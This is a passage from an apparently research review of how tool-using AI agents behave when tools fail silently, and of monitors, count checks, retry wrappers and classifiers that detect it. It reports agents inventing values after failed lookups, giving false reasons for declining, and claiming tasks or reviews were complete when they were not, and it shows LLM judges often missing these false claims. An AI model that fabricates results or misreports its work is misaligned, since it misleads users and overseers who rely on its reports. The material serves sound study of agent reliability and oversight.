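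Larger models were better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovery. Among the six openly available models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate about 18 points higher when tools worked and a recovery rate about 5 points higher. Six models from several developers are weak evidence of a trend, but Kaynar and colleagues' comparison of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek also suggests that models that are better at a task aren't always more cautious about its inputs. ToolMaze has since been used to test defenses, including the warnings that *Outcome Monitors* (2026) attaches to suspicious results.

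### Empty, unreadable and outdated results

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies honesty. The researchers asked the model for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and forced it to call that tool. The tool never returned a usable value, however often the model tried, so the only honest answer was that the lookup had failed.

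They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's reply did not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as claiming that the model is not allowed to access account balances when it has a tool for that. "Dishonest" here describes only the statement, not any motive. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model by late 2026, gave dishonest answers to 14.1% of 688 questions. The rate depended almost entirely on what the tool returned.

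| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "Success", with the value replaced by a redaction mark | 45.3% |
| "Success", with an unreadable value such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| "Success", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the field that held the answer | 14.0% |
| "Success", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
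| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |

The rate counts a reply that repeats the unusable content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", the same as one that invents a balance of $4,182.30. The invented balance is much worse, because a customer who reads the garbled reply will know that something is wrong.

The result for cut-off replies seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues, who found that truncated data caused the most fabrication, but the two experiments removed different things. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the requested value itself was missing, so the gap was obvious. In the revenue example, half the rows remained, so the agent still had something to add up. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing whether the remaining data still looks like a complete answer, not just that some of it was cut off. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which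 reviews several fault-injection studies, also warns that their numbers are not directly comparable, although the studies agree that silent faults are the hardest.

Outdated values can be just as hard to recognize. If a stock count from last week has the usual format and no date, nothing in the reply shows its age. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes stale values among its silent errors, along with shifted numbers and near-duplicates of the right item. All of these would pass a strict format check. The harness could detect the stale count by comparing its timestamp with the current time, if the tool returned one.

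Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions that nine widely used agent frameworks give to models, and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. They then added an instruction that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The instruction listed empty, redacted and unreadable results as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the result, without the option to report a failure, reduced them only to 6.5%.

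The harness can read the status line with a simple text match, so a monitor can check it with little computation. At least 99.7% of the model's answers were honest when it wrote FAILED, but it fabricated almost half the time when it left the line out. The tool failed on every question in this benchmark, so the figures don't measure how often the model would write FAILED about a good result. The status line is also useful only if the model notices the problem. An agent that accepts three of five items as the whole parcel would presumably write OK.

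### Faults in live services

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how the tools would fail. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services and recorded the replies. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none. With the size written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Every reply had a 200 status, the HTTP code for a successful request.

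The empty result looks suspicious, but the large one looks like a good answer even though the service has dropped one of the conditions. To detect such cases, Li and colleagues used a metamorphic relation, comparing the results of each altered request with those of a correct request and of a request without the condition. If the altered request returns the same records as the request without the condition, the service has ignored the condition.

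They scored 219 altered requests to 27 vendors and found that the form of the documentation predicted the outcome. Some parameters have rules that software can check, such as a list of permitted values. Excluding requests that the service interpreted correctly, none of the 111 wrong values for these parameters failed silently. When the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. All requests passed through an intermediary called Monid, which produced 110 of the 111 error messages before the vendor received anything, so these cases barely tested the vendors' own checks. The authors disclose that they work for Monid, which gives them an interest in showing that such a layer is useful.

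Agents also ran into these faults without sabotage. Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks, such as finding people who work in information security. The description of the "department" parameter gave only one of at least eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, failures fell to 0 of 89.

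In 94 runs, the agent ended with an empty result. It tried another term in 11 of them and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no such people existed, although about a third of those answers included some caution. In 12%, it supplied a figure of its own, such as "5 to 7 million engineers". One agent removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records.

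Even comparing requests would miss another failure. A car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, agents searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings. The service correctly answered the request it received, but that request differed from the user's. Only a monitor that compares the tool call with the original task could notice the difference. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues for examining the whole chain from agent to service.

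Simulated tools rarely reproduce such behavior because a simulator generates replies from a service's documentation, which does not mention that the service ignores misspelled filters. An agent can therefore do well on a simulated benchmark without ever encountering this kind of fault.

### What injected faults cannot show about frequency

Fault-injection experiments estimate how often an agent fabricates after a given fault (q), but not the share of tasks in which that fault occurs (p), which depends on the operator's own tools. If each task has at most one fault, the expected share of tasks with a fabrication is the sum of p × q over all faults.

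The mix of faults can matter as much as their number. Suppose that 220 of a shop's 10,000 tasks run into a fault. Kaynar and colleagues' rates imply about 38 fabrications if 200 of the faults are permission errors and 20 are truncated results, but about 80 if those counts are reversed. The study's overall rate of 17.3% reflects the mix of faults that the researchers chose. It happens to fit the first mix here, but the rate for the second would be about 36%.

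The live tests don't show how often these faults occur in normal use either. Li and colleagues deliberately sent wrong values to services that were cheap to query and returned enough data to compare. When they repeated the agent tasks with two other vendors, 355 tool calls produced no falsely empty result, partly because the parameters used common standards that the models already knew, such as "fr" for French. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 research APIs, which shows that a plausible mistake can trigger a fault but not how often agents make that mistake.

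The value of q also varies. It was 38.3% for one kind of truncation and 3.5% for another, and it differed several-fold between models on the same tasks. An operator can measure q by injecting faults into a test copy of its own tools, starting with truncated lists and ignored filters. Estimating p requires comparing a random sample of finished tasks from live traffic, including tasks that raised no alarm, with an independent record.

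## Trials of checks that run while the agent works

A check that runs during the task can stop a wrong refund before the shop pays it. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor did little about truncated data because it responded only to errors. To catch silent faults, a monitor has to compare each result with some expectation. *Outcome Monitors* tests expectations learned from past results. SilentGuard, a system by Dip and colleagues, instead sends the tool extra queries and compares the replies.

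### Contracts learned from past results

An outcome contract is a property that a tool's results should satisfy. In *Outcome Monitors*, a program mines contracts from recorded runs in which every tool worked. For each tool, it keeps patterns that held in every recorded result, if it has enough examples of them:

- Certain fields are always present, with the same types.
- A field repeats part of the request. For example, a question about a flight returns the same flight number (at least two examples).
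- A number, such as a price, is always positive (three examples).
- A text field, such as a currency code, takes at most eight different values (four examples).
- One number follows from another by a fixed formula y = αx + β (four examples).
- One date never comes before another (two examples).

These minimums are low, so the program can learn coincidences. One contract linked a shopping cart's subtotal to the number of items in it, which would fail in a real shop once a customer bought something at a different price. The program mined all its contracts from 400 recorded workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model. In the trial, the contracts for each task came only from runs of other tasks.

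If a result breaks a contract, the harness passes the result on unchanged and attaches a note. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text. The note gave the field name, the expected type and the type received. It also listed the original tool and another weather service as tools that could supply the reading. The list only includes tools that the agent already has, and the agent can ignore the note.

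### What the notes achieved

The main trial used 80 difficult workflows from ToolMaze, the benchmark in which simulated tools return faulty replies that common sense could catch. Four models from DeepSeek and Qwen ran each workflow with and without the notes. With the notes, completion rose from 10.9% (35 of 320 runs) to 28.1% (90 runs), though most runs still failed. In 62 pairs of runs only the agent with notes succeeded, and in seven only the agent without them did. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 5 of the 80 workflows without the notes and 20 with them.

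The list of alternative tools seems to have produced most of the benefit. A control experiment on two models tested a general warning, attached to every tool result, that the result might be unreliable. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs without the warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 with both the warning and the list. Because the warning appeared on good and bad results alike, this experiment doesn't directly test notes that appear only when a result breaks a contract. A separate comparison did use such notes, all with the list. Agents completed 40 of 114 runs when the notes described the specific problem and 43 when they gave a general caution, so the description had no detectable benefit. The experiments were too small to reliably detect differences below about 18 percentage points.

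In another comparison, agents completed 46 of 114 runs when every result carried a warning and the list, and 33 when only suspicious results did. Contracts are still needed because they produced only 80 to 91 notes per model, against around 600 when every result carried a warning. On ordinary traffic, almost all the notes from warning about everything would concern good results.

Contracts raise false alarms too. They flagged 1.39% of correct results in one audit, and because a run contains many results, 14 of 114 fault-free runs received at least one mistaken note. Of those 114 runs, 74 succeeded with the monitor and 74 without it, though five succeeded only with it and five only without it.

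Another trial used τ-bench, a simulated retail support desk much like the shop. When the order tool returned an impossible order status, notes raised the number of tasks one DeepSeek model completed from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the amount paid didn't match the item total, completion stayed at 35 out of 50 with or without notes. Agents could finish most of those tasks despite the wrong total, so there were fewer failures for the notes to prevent.

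### Faults that no contract describes

A contract can only catch a fault that breaks a pattern it covers. *Outcome Monitors* tests this limit with eight fault types modelled on Wu's incidents from a real assistant. The person who wrote them had not seen the contract types. Detection fell to about 46% on these faults. On one model's runs, the contracts caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as fields that had shifted position, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. Across two models, they caught none of the 16 truncated results, the fault closest to the shop's short list.

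The notes did not change task completion in this test, but completion was a poor measure of harm. In runs without notes, the corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 cases where it could have been traced, and 17 of those 27 runs still passed the benchmark.

The same contract miner also ran on 53,078 replies recorded from 427 public tools, with no injected faults. It flagged 0.8% of the replies it had not learned from. One flagged reply, from an airport service, was marked as successful but contained an "invalid ident" error. Nobody checked all the flags, so the rate of real failures is unknown.

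### Checking a count with two more queries

Wrong counts are a hard case for learned contracts, and Dip and colleagues' survey of 15 public research APIs shows how easily they arise. They sent each API two or three plausible but wrong filter names. Ten APIs ignored at least one of them and returned the count for the unfiltered query with a 200 (success) status. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, reported 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct 4,225. The other five APIs rejected the wrong names with an error. Three APIs also ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, and six of 14 returned fewer records per page than requested without warning. Eleven of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

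The figure 2,921,148 is a positive whole number in the right field, so it breaks none of the learned patterns. Showing that it is wrong takes more information, and SilentGuard gets it from the same API. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. Each of those records either meets a second condition B or doesn't, and no record does both. Therefore

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

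Suppose a catalog holds 120 tumor samples, of which 30 passed quality control. A working API returns 30 for samples that passed and 90 for those that didn't, which add up to 120. If the API ignores the quality filter, both queries return 120. These add up to 240, not 120, so at least one reply must be wrong. Without the check, the agent would have reported 120 samples instead of 30.

SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition.

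Like other metamorphic relations, the identity misses errors that are the same in every query. For example, an API that matches the beginnings of words may also count records marked "tumor-adjacent" in a search for "tumor". Dip and colleagues also built an API that returned false counts that were consistent with each other, and the check caught only 2.8% of them.

The check can also reject a correct count. An API might count the 30 samples correctly but ignore the word "not", so that the second query also returns 30 and the two counts add up to 60 instead of 120. The same can happen if the database leaves samples without a quality result out of both groups. In these cases, the failed check proves that the API doesn't handle the queries as the identity requires, but not that the agent's number is wrong.

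### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Detecting a bad result is useful only if someone acts on it. Dip and colleagues tested this with 36 questions, each asking how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only counts, and its faults repeated on every call. Seven openly available models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault.

An LLM judge given only the request and the reply barely helped. Wrong answers stayed at 71.7% when the agent received the judge's verdict as advice, and at 70.8% when the harness blocked the results the judge rejected. When the judge was also given the extra queries from the count check, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%, but advice still left them at 71.2%. In the advice runs, this judge flagged 82.4% of those with a fault, but the agent reported the suspect count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

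This happened partly because the agents had no clear permission to abstain. When the count check gave only a plain warning, 70.1% of answers were wrong. Adding a prompt that allowed the agent to answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. With the same prompt but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the agents could not tell which counts were bad.

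SilentGuard takes the decision away from the agent:

1. The harness runs the count check on each result.
2. If the check fails, the harness sends the request again and repeats the check.
3. If it fails a second time, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent to query differently or to abstain.
4. The harness accepts a final count only if it passed the check. After two rejected answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

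This left 1.7% of answers wrong, and no model exceeded 3.7%. Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. Hiding the failed count matters, because 8.8% of answers were wrong in a version that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible. Agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

Dip and colleagues later ran the main comparisons on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the API had a silent fault.

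| | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Count withheld | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol was wrong most often without a check but responded well to warnings. Terra and Luna did not respond well, so an operator can't assume that a recent model will act on a warning. Across the three models, warnings lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, while withholding raised it to 98.1%. It is unclear why warnings lowered accuracy, since the check raised no false alarms on clean results in a separate test without a model. Telling the models to run the count check themselves worked badly because, although they gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time under faults, they were correct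 on just 20.4% of fault-free tasks.

The GPT-5.6 runs took place on an internal platform at Genentech, where some of the researchers work. Company policy prevents them from releasing the logs, so outsiders can't verify these counts, though they can repeat the experiment with the published tasks.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by abstaining. When the API had a fault, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count and 2.4% gave the correct answer, compared with 16.4% for agents without a check. Those agents were sometimes right because a fault doesn't always change the number. SilentGuard's extra queries also roughly doubled the time for a run with a fault, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, although the LLM judge took 47.2.

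The 1.7% applies to faults that the count check can usually detect. Dip and colleagues wrote six more fault types after finishing the method, and tested them on the harness without an agent. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. Nearly all the remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the identity true.

The harness can instead repair the count by combining other queries. On the original faults, this gave a correct answer in 57.3% of runs. On the six new fault types, however, it released 49 wrong counts labelled as verified, a label that gives users less reason to doubt them.

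Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and a withheld one 0, withholding raises the total score when λ exceeds the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. For counts with the original faults, that ratio is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2, so the check is justified even if errors are only mildly harmful. For the new fault types, the ratio is about 0.5.

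The checks work less well for lists of records. The harness checks, among other things, that every returned record meets the conditions, but no such check can reveal every record that the API left out. With new fault types, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct ones fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. The harness therefore lost about 1.9 correct lists for each wrong one it prevented, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong list does nearly twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

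### Risk against coverage

Any monitor can reduce wrong answers by abstaining more often, so the number of wrong answers alone doesn't show whether the monitor can tell good results from bad ones. A fairer comparison uses both coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Dip and colleagues calculated that, when a quarter of tasks had a fault, the unguarded agent answered 90% of tasks and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, it answered 67% of tasks and 3.3% of the answers were wrong. In 1,000 tasks, wrong answers would fall from about 220 to 22 and correct answers from about 680 to 650, so most of the answers lost would have been wrong.

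Real traffic probably contains far fewer faults, so false alarms from learned contracts would matter more there. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result only if the failed check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%. For a contract that held in n clean examples, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so a contract needs at least 98 clean examples before its failure can cause a result to be withheld. None of the learned contracts in the ToolMaze trial had that many, so SilentGuard only attached warnings.

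Abstaining at random reduces the share of tasks an agent answers without reducing the error rate among its answers, so it is a useful baseline for a monitor. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared a simple monitor with this baseline. The monitor made the agent abstain after a second tool error or malformed request, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the agent abstained on 33.5%, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

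Only about four points of the apparent 23-point improvement came from choosing the right tasks. Random abstention at the same rate would have reduced the share from 55.8% to 37.1% (55.8% × (1 − 0.335)). Under stricter scoring, on 475 of the tasks, this advantage disappeared. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, and the agent without the monitor had got 100 of them wrong, whereas a random choice of 186 would have included about 130 such tasks.

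The rule about unsupported numbers did particularly badly, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented values.

### When a warning is enough

In *Outcome Monitors*, advisory notes more than doubled completion, but Dip and colleagues found that warnings barely reduced wrong answers on the open models. Both findings can be right because the trials tested different situations.

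The trials differ partly in the kind of fault they test. ToolMaze includes replies such as negative prices, which learned contracts often catch. On Dip and colleagues' own benchmark, the same kind of contracts flagged only 3.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of fault-free runs. Even blocking the flagged results left 70.9% of answers wrong, because the contracts missed most of the faults.

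But the plain warning from the count check did reach the agents, and they still gave wrong answers. The agents' options probably mattered. In ToolMaze, another tool can often do the same job, and the note names it. In the counting tasks, repeating the query returned the same wrong number, so the agent had to work out the right one from other queries. The harness could work it out in more than half of the runs. When a warning also named tools for recovery, agents still got only 9.8% of counts right, although wrong answers fell to 37.2% because many agents abstained.

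ToolMaze's standard prompt also tells agents to stop and report the problem if no tool can complete a step, so it already gives them the permission to abstain that made a large difference in the counting tasks.

Finally, the trials measured success differently. ToolMaze counts completed workflows, whereas Dip and colleagues counted wrong answers and did not treat abstentions as wrong. A warning that only made agents give up would therefore reduce wrong answers without increasing completed workflows.

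An operator's choice between adding a note and withholding the value depends mostly on whether the agent can get the information elsewhere. If the shop's order database returns an impossible status and the warehouse system holds the same data, a note pointing the agent there may be enough. If there is no second source and an exact check has failed, the harness should withhold the value.

### Rejecting a bad request

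Sometimes the fault lies in the agent's own request, so the agent can fix it. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs, with one filter name replaced by a wrong one that the API was known to ignore. Without a check, the open models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs and correct ones in 3.5%. With SilentGuard, they gave wrong answers in 21.3% of runs and correct ones in 69.5%.

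Almost all of that gain came from a simple check. Before a request runs, the harness compares its parameter names with the API's published list and returns an error if any name isn't there. The agent can then read the error and correct a request that would otherwise have failed silently. With this check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong and 70.8% were correct. Unlike withholding, the check increases correct answers as well as reducing wrong ones.

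The parameter check can't inspect a filter written inside a free-form search string, which some of these APIs use. It also can't catch a bad value for a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong despite the check. A second check changes the filter's value and tests whether the count changes, since an ignored filter always gives the same count. Adding it cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but the agents mostly abstained, and only 2.9% of answers were correct.

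### Where simple retries win

Blind retry sends every tool call twice and uses the second reply. On ToolMaze, it beat SilentGuard when faults were brief, contrary to Dip and colleagues' predictions. The table gives the share of workflows completed.

| How long the fault lasts | No retry | SilentGuard | Blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call only | 39.9% | 47.6% | 60.4% |
| First two calls | 32.5% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
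| Every call | 25.6% | 24.4% | 27.0% |

SilentGuard repeats a call only after a check fails, and on ToolMaze it had to rely on learned contracts, which miss some faults. Blind retry doesn't need to detect faults, but its advantage disappears if the fault persists. With the misnamed filters on real APIs, 89.5% of answers were wrong with blind retry, almost the same share as without it.

Retrying is also dangerous for calls that change something. In the ToolMaze runs, blind retry repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

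### Reading the record after a write

Even without blind retry, an agent may repeat a payment because it doesn't know the first one succeeded. For example, a refund service might process an $84 refund and then lose its connection before it replies. The agent sees a timeout and tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a tool-call wrapper that checks the record first.

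After an ambiguous result such as a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the current state. For the refund, it would look for an $84 payment on the blender order. If it finds the payment, it reports success. If the payment is definitely absent, it retries. If the record is inconclusive, perhaps because the database takes a moment to show new entries, it waits and checks again, up to a limit. Each attempt at the same action carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

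The test needs to cover everything the action should have done. Mansoor and colleagues use a task in which the agent records an invoice. Checking only that a new row exists would miss a row with the wrong amount, so their test also compares the invoice number and amount. Someone has to write such a test for each kind of action.

In simulations with injected faults, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions while agents completed a similar share of tasks. The evidence is narrow because the trial used one small model and two kinds of task. The comparison agent was also instructed to retry without checking, and a more careful agent might have needed less help.

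The published procedure also misses some silent failures because it reads the record only after an ambiguous reply and accepts a reply of "success" without checking. For example, it would not detect that a service had reported success but saved only half the changes. The harness should therefore read the record after every important write, although this would not catch the kettle refund, which matches the agent's request, or the missing refund, which involves no write.

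### Checking an action before it runs

A deterministic policy gate is ordinary code that blocks proposed actions that break a business rule. *Outcome Monitors* cites *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) as an example of a system that rejects such actions before they run. A gate that enforced the shop's clearance exclusion would keep working even if the model got worse at reading the policy. But a degraded model might also start refusing refunds that customers deserve, and those cases would never reach a gate on payments.

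Althoubi's checks instead test whether the tool can carry out the action as written. For shell commands, his verifier checks that the syntax is valid, that the program exists, and that its documentation lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of 7,944 invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands. The options test caused all the false alarms, because the verifier sometimes failed to extract valid options from the help text. When it abstained on one ambiguous class of options, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% with no loss of detection.

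These rates need careful interpretation because four fifths of the test commands were invalid. If only 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, about 16% of the alarms from a verifier with the original 10.0% rate would be correct. Invalid commands also usually fail cleanly, so catching them early mostly saves time.

The results for code edits are more relevant to silent failure. Althoubi made 640 edits to real Python files and varied how each edit identified the place to change. Edits that used line numbers silently damaged the file in 99.1% of cases when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even without a shift, because several functions had the same name. Edits that quoted the existing code exactly never changed the wrong place. If the quoted code had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

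Finding the text to edit by exact quotation often fails when files change, so some tools accept an approximate match. Approximate matching silently misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts. Althoubi's method accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next-best candidate. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

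The same idea could make refunds safer. A refund tool that takes only an order number accepts any valid one, much like an edit that uses line numbers. If the tool also required the name of the damaged item, it could reject a request that paired the kettle's order number with the word "blender". It would still pay if the agent had misread the complaint and sent the kettle's order number with the word "kettle". Althoubi's checks have the same limit, because they establish that an action matches its target but not that the agent chose the right target.

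## Recorded agent runs: false claims of success and the monitors that miss them

Researchers can use benchmarks to study silent failures without breaking any tools. The benchmarks store the correct final state of the database for every task, and many publish a full record of each agent's run. Researchers can compare what the agent told the customer with what the database shows, then test whether a monitor that sees only the run can spot the false claims.

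### Comparing the claim with the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani, applies this design to τ²-bench, the successor to the simulated support desk τ-bench. A language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent scores 1 if the final state matches the specification and 0 otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard, covering eight model families that include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs.

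A program sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. It counted phrases such as "has been processed" or "you're all set" as claims of success, and "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. It labeled messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, as ambiguous. A person who read 200 of the unambiguous runs agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

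The program counts a run as a false success if the database is wrong and the agent's message claims success. This covers a run in which the shop's agent claims a refund it never made, but also one in which it wrongly refunds the kettle and truthfully writes that a $61 refund has been processed. The rates therefore combine actions that never happened with real actions that did the wrong thing.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
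|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | about 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write reasons why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. An operator choosing a model also needs its failure rate, because a model that fails often can produce more false claims in total than one that rarely fails but usually reports its failures as successes.

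### False reports in other settings

On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, the agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so no program has to interpret its wording. The available runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. Across all their runs, the other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false.

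The share was higher on easy tasks (88.2% of failures) than on the hardest (70.1%). It was also higher for Spotify tasks (94.5%) than for Amazon tasks (65.2%), perhaps because a missing order is harder to overlook.

Newer models also make false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The study asked each agent to review a set of files small enough for the model to take in at once, and recorded everything the agent's tools returned. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in those results.

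By this lenient test, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the agent's own tool results, so they could detect false statements about the work even when the work turned out well.

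### The low rate in telecom

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. The 3% rate therefore suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check. This is plausible, since an agent is unlikely to say that a phone works when the customer has just reported that it doesn't.

The evidence is thin, however. Telecom is the only domain of this kind in the benchmark, and it produced just 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ from those in the other two domains, because an unsuccessful troubleshooting session has a natural ending, a transfer to a human, which the program counts as an honest failure. Of the telecom failures, 79% were honest. Advani therefore treats the effect of customer checks as a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

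### What AUROC measures

Many of these studies grade monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The monitor scores each run by how suspicious it looks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct run, with a tie counting as half.

For example, suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct runs score 0.6 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score correct runs higher than false successes.

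AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are. This makes it convenient for comparing monitors, but it also means an operator can't work out from AUROC how many alarms will be real.

### How LLM judges did

Advani gave about 295 of the τ²-bench runs to five LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge had to give a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. Some prompts left out the agent's last message or everything the agent had written, while others included a checklist or an instruction to review the run turn by turn.

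Most of the AUROC values lay between 0.5 and 0.6. The best, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it judged without seeing the agent's last message. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take. This gave them more information than the agent had, but the best of them reached only 0.63.

Advani's explanation is that judges mistake confident wording for evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended with a claim of success as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome.

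Wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the idea more directly by randomizing whether judges of code changes saw the agent's final message. Seeing the message had no measurable effect on how often they accepted failed changes. Confident wording could still matter more in a support chat, where much of the run is what the agent tells the customer.

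The AppWorld test used 200 runs, all of which had failed. Agents had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54, and Advani concludes that judges took long sequences of tool calls as a sign of success. But the judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" every time. A perfect judge would treat both halves alike and score 0.5, so 0.54 doesn't show that a judge is bad at this task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.27 with a checklist is more informative, because it means the judge usually rated false successes as more complete than honest failures.

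### Classifiers that count words and calls

Advani's alternative is much simpler than a language model. A program counts the words and word pairs in each run and gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs. A standard classifier then learns from labeled runs which words and pairs go with false success. Checking a run this way takes about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a judge. For AppWorld, the program counts tool calls instead of words. The strongest signs of false success in AppWorld were sequences of calls that only read data before the agent reported that it was done.

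The classifier's AUROC on τ²-bench depended heavily on how much the test runs resembled the training runs.

| Test runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the same collection | 0.94 |
| From a model family absent from training | 0.91 |
| On tasks absent from training | 0.83 |
| From retail after training on airline, or the reverse | 0.67 |

The 0.83 is the fairest estimate for an operator whose customers keep bringing new problems. The drop to 0.67 shows that the classifier learns a particular business's vocabulary. With 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain, a simpler linear version improved from 0.69 to 0.83, while the version in the table got worse. An operator would therefore need a few hundred runs that someone had already checked against the true final state. If that check takes little effort, the operator may as well do it for every run and skip the classifier.

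On AppWorld, the classifier reached 0.95 on tasks absent from training, but again all 1,879 runs were failures. It learned to separate agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which anyone can read in the status field. The result doesn't show whether the classifier can separate false reports of success from true ones, which is what an operator needs.

### What reviewers would receive

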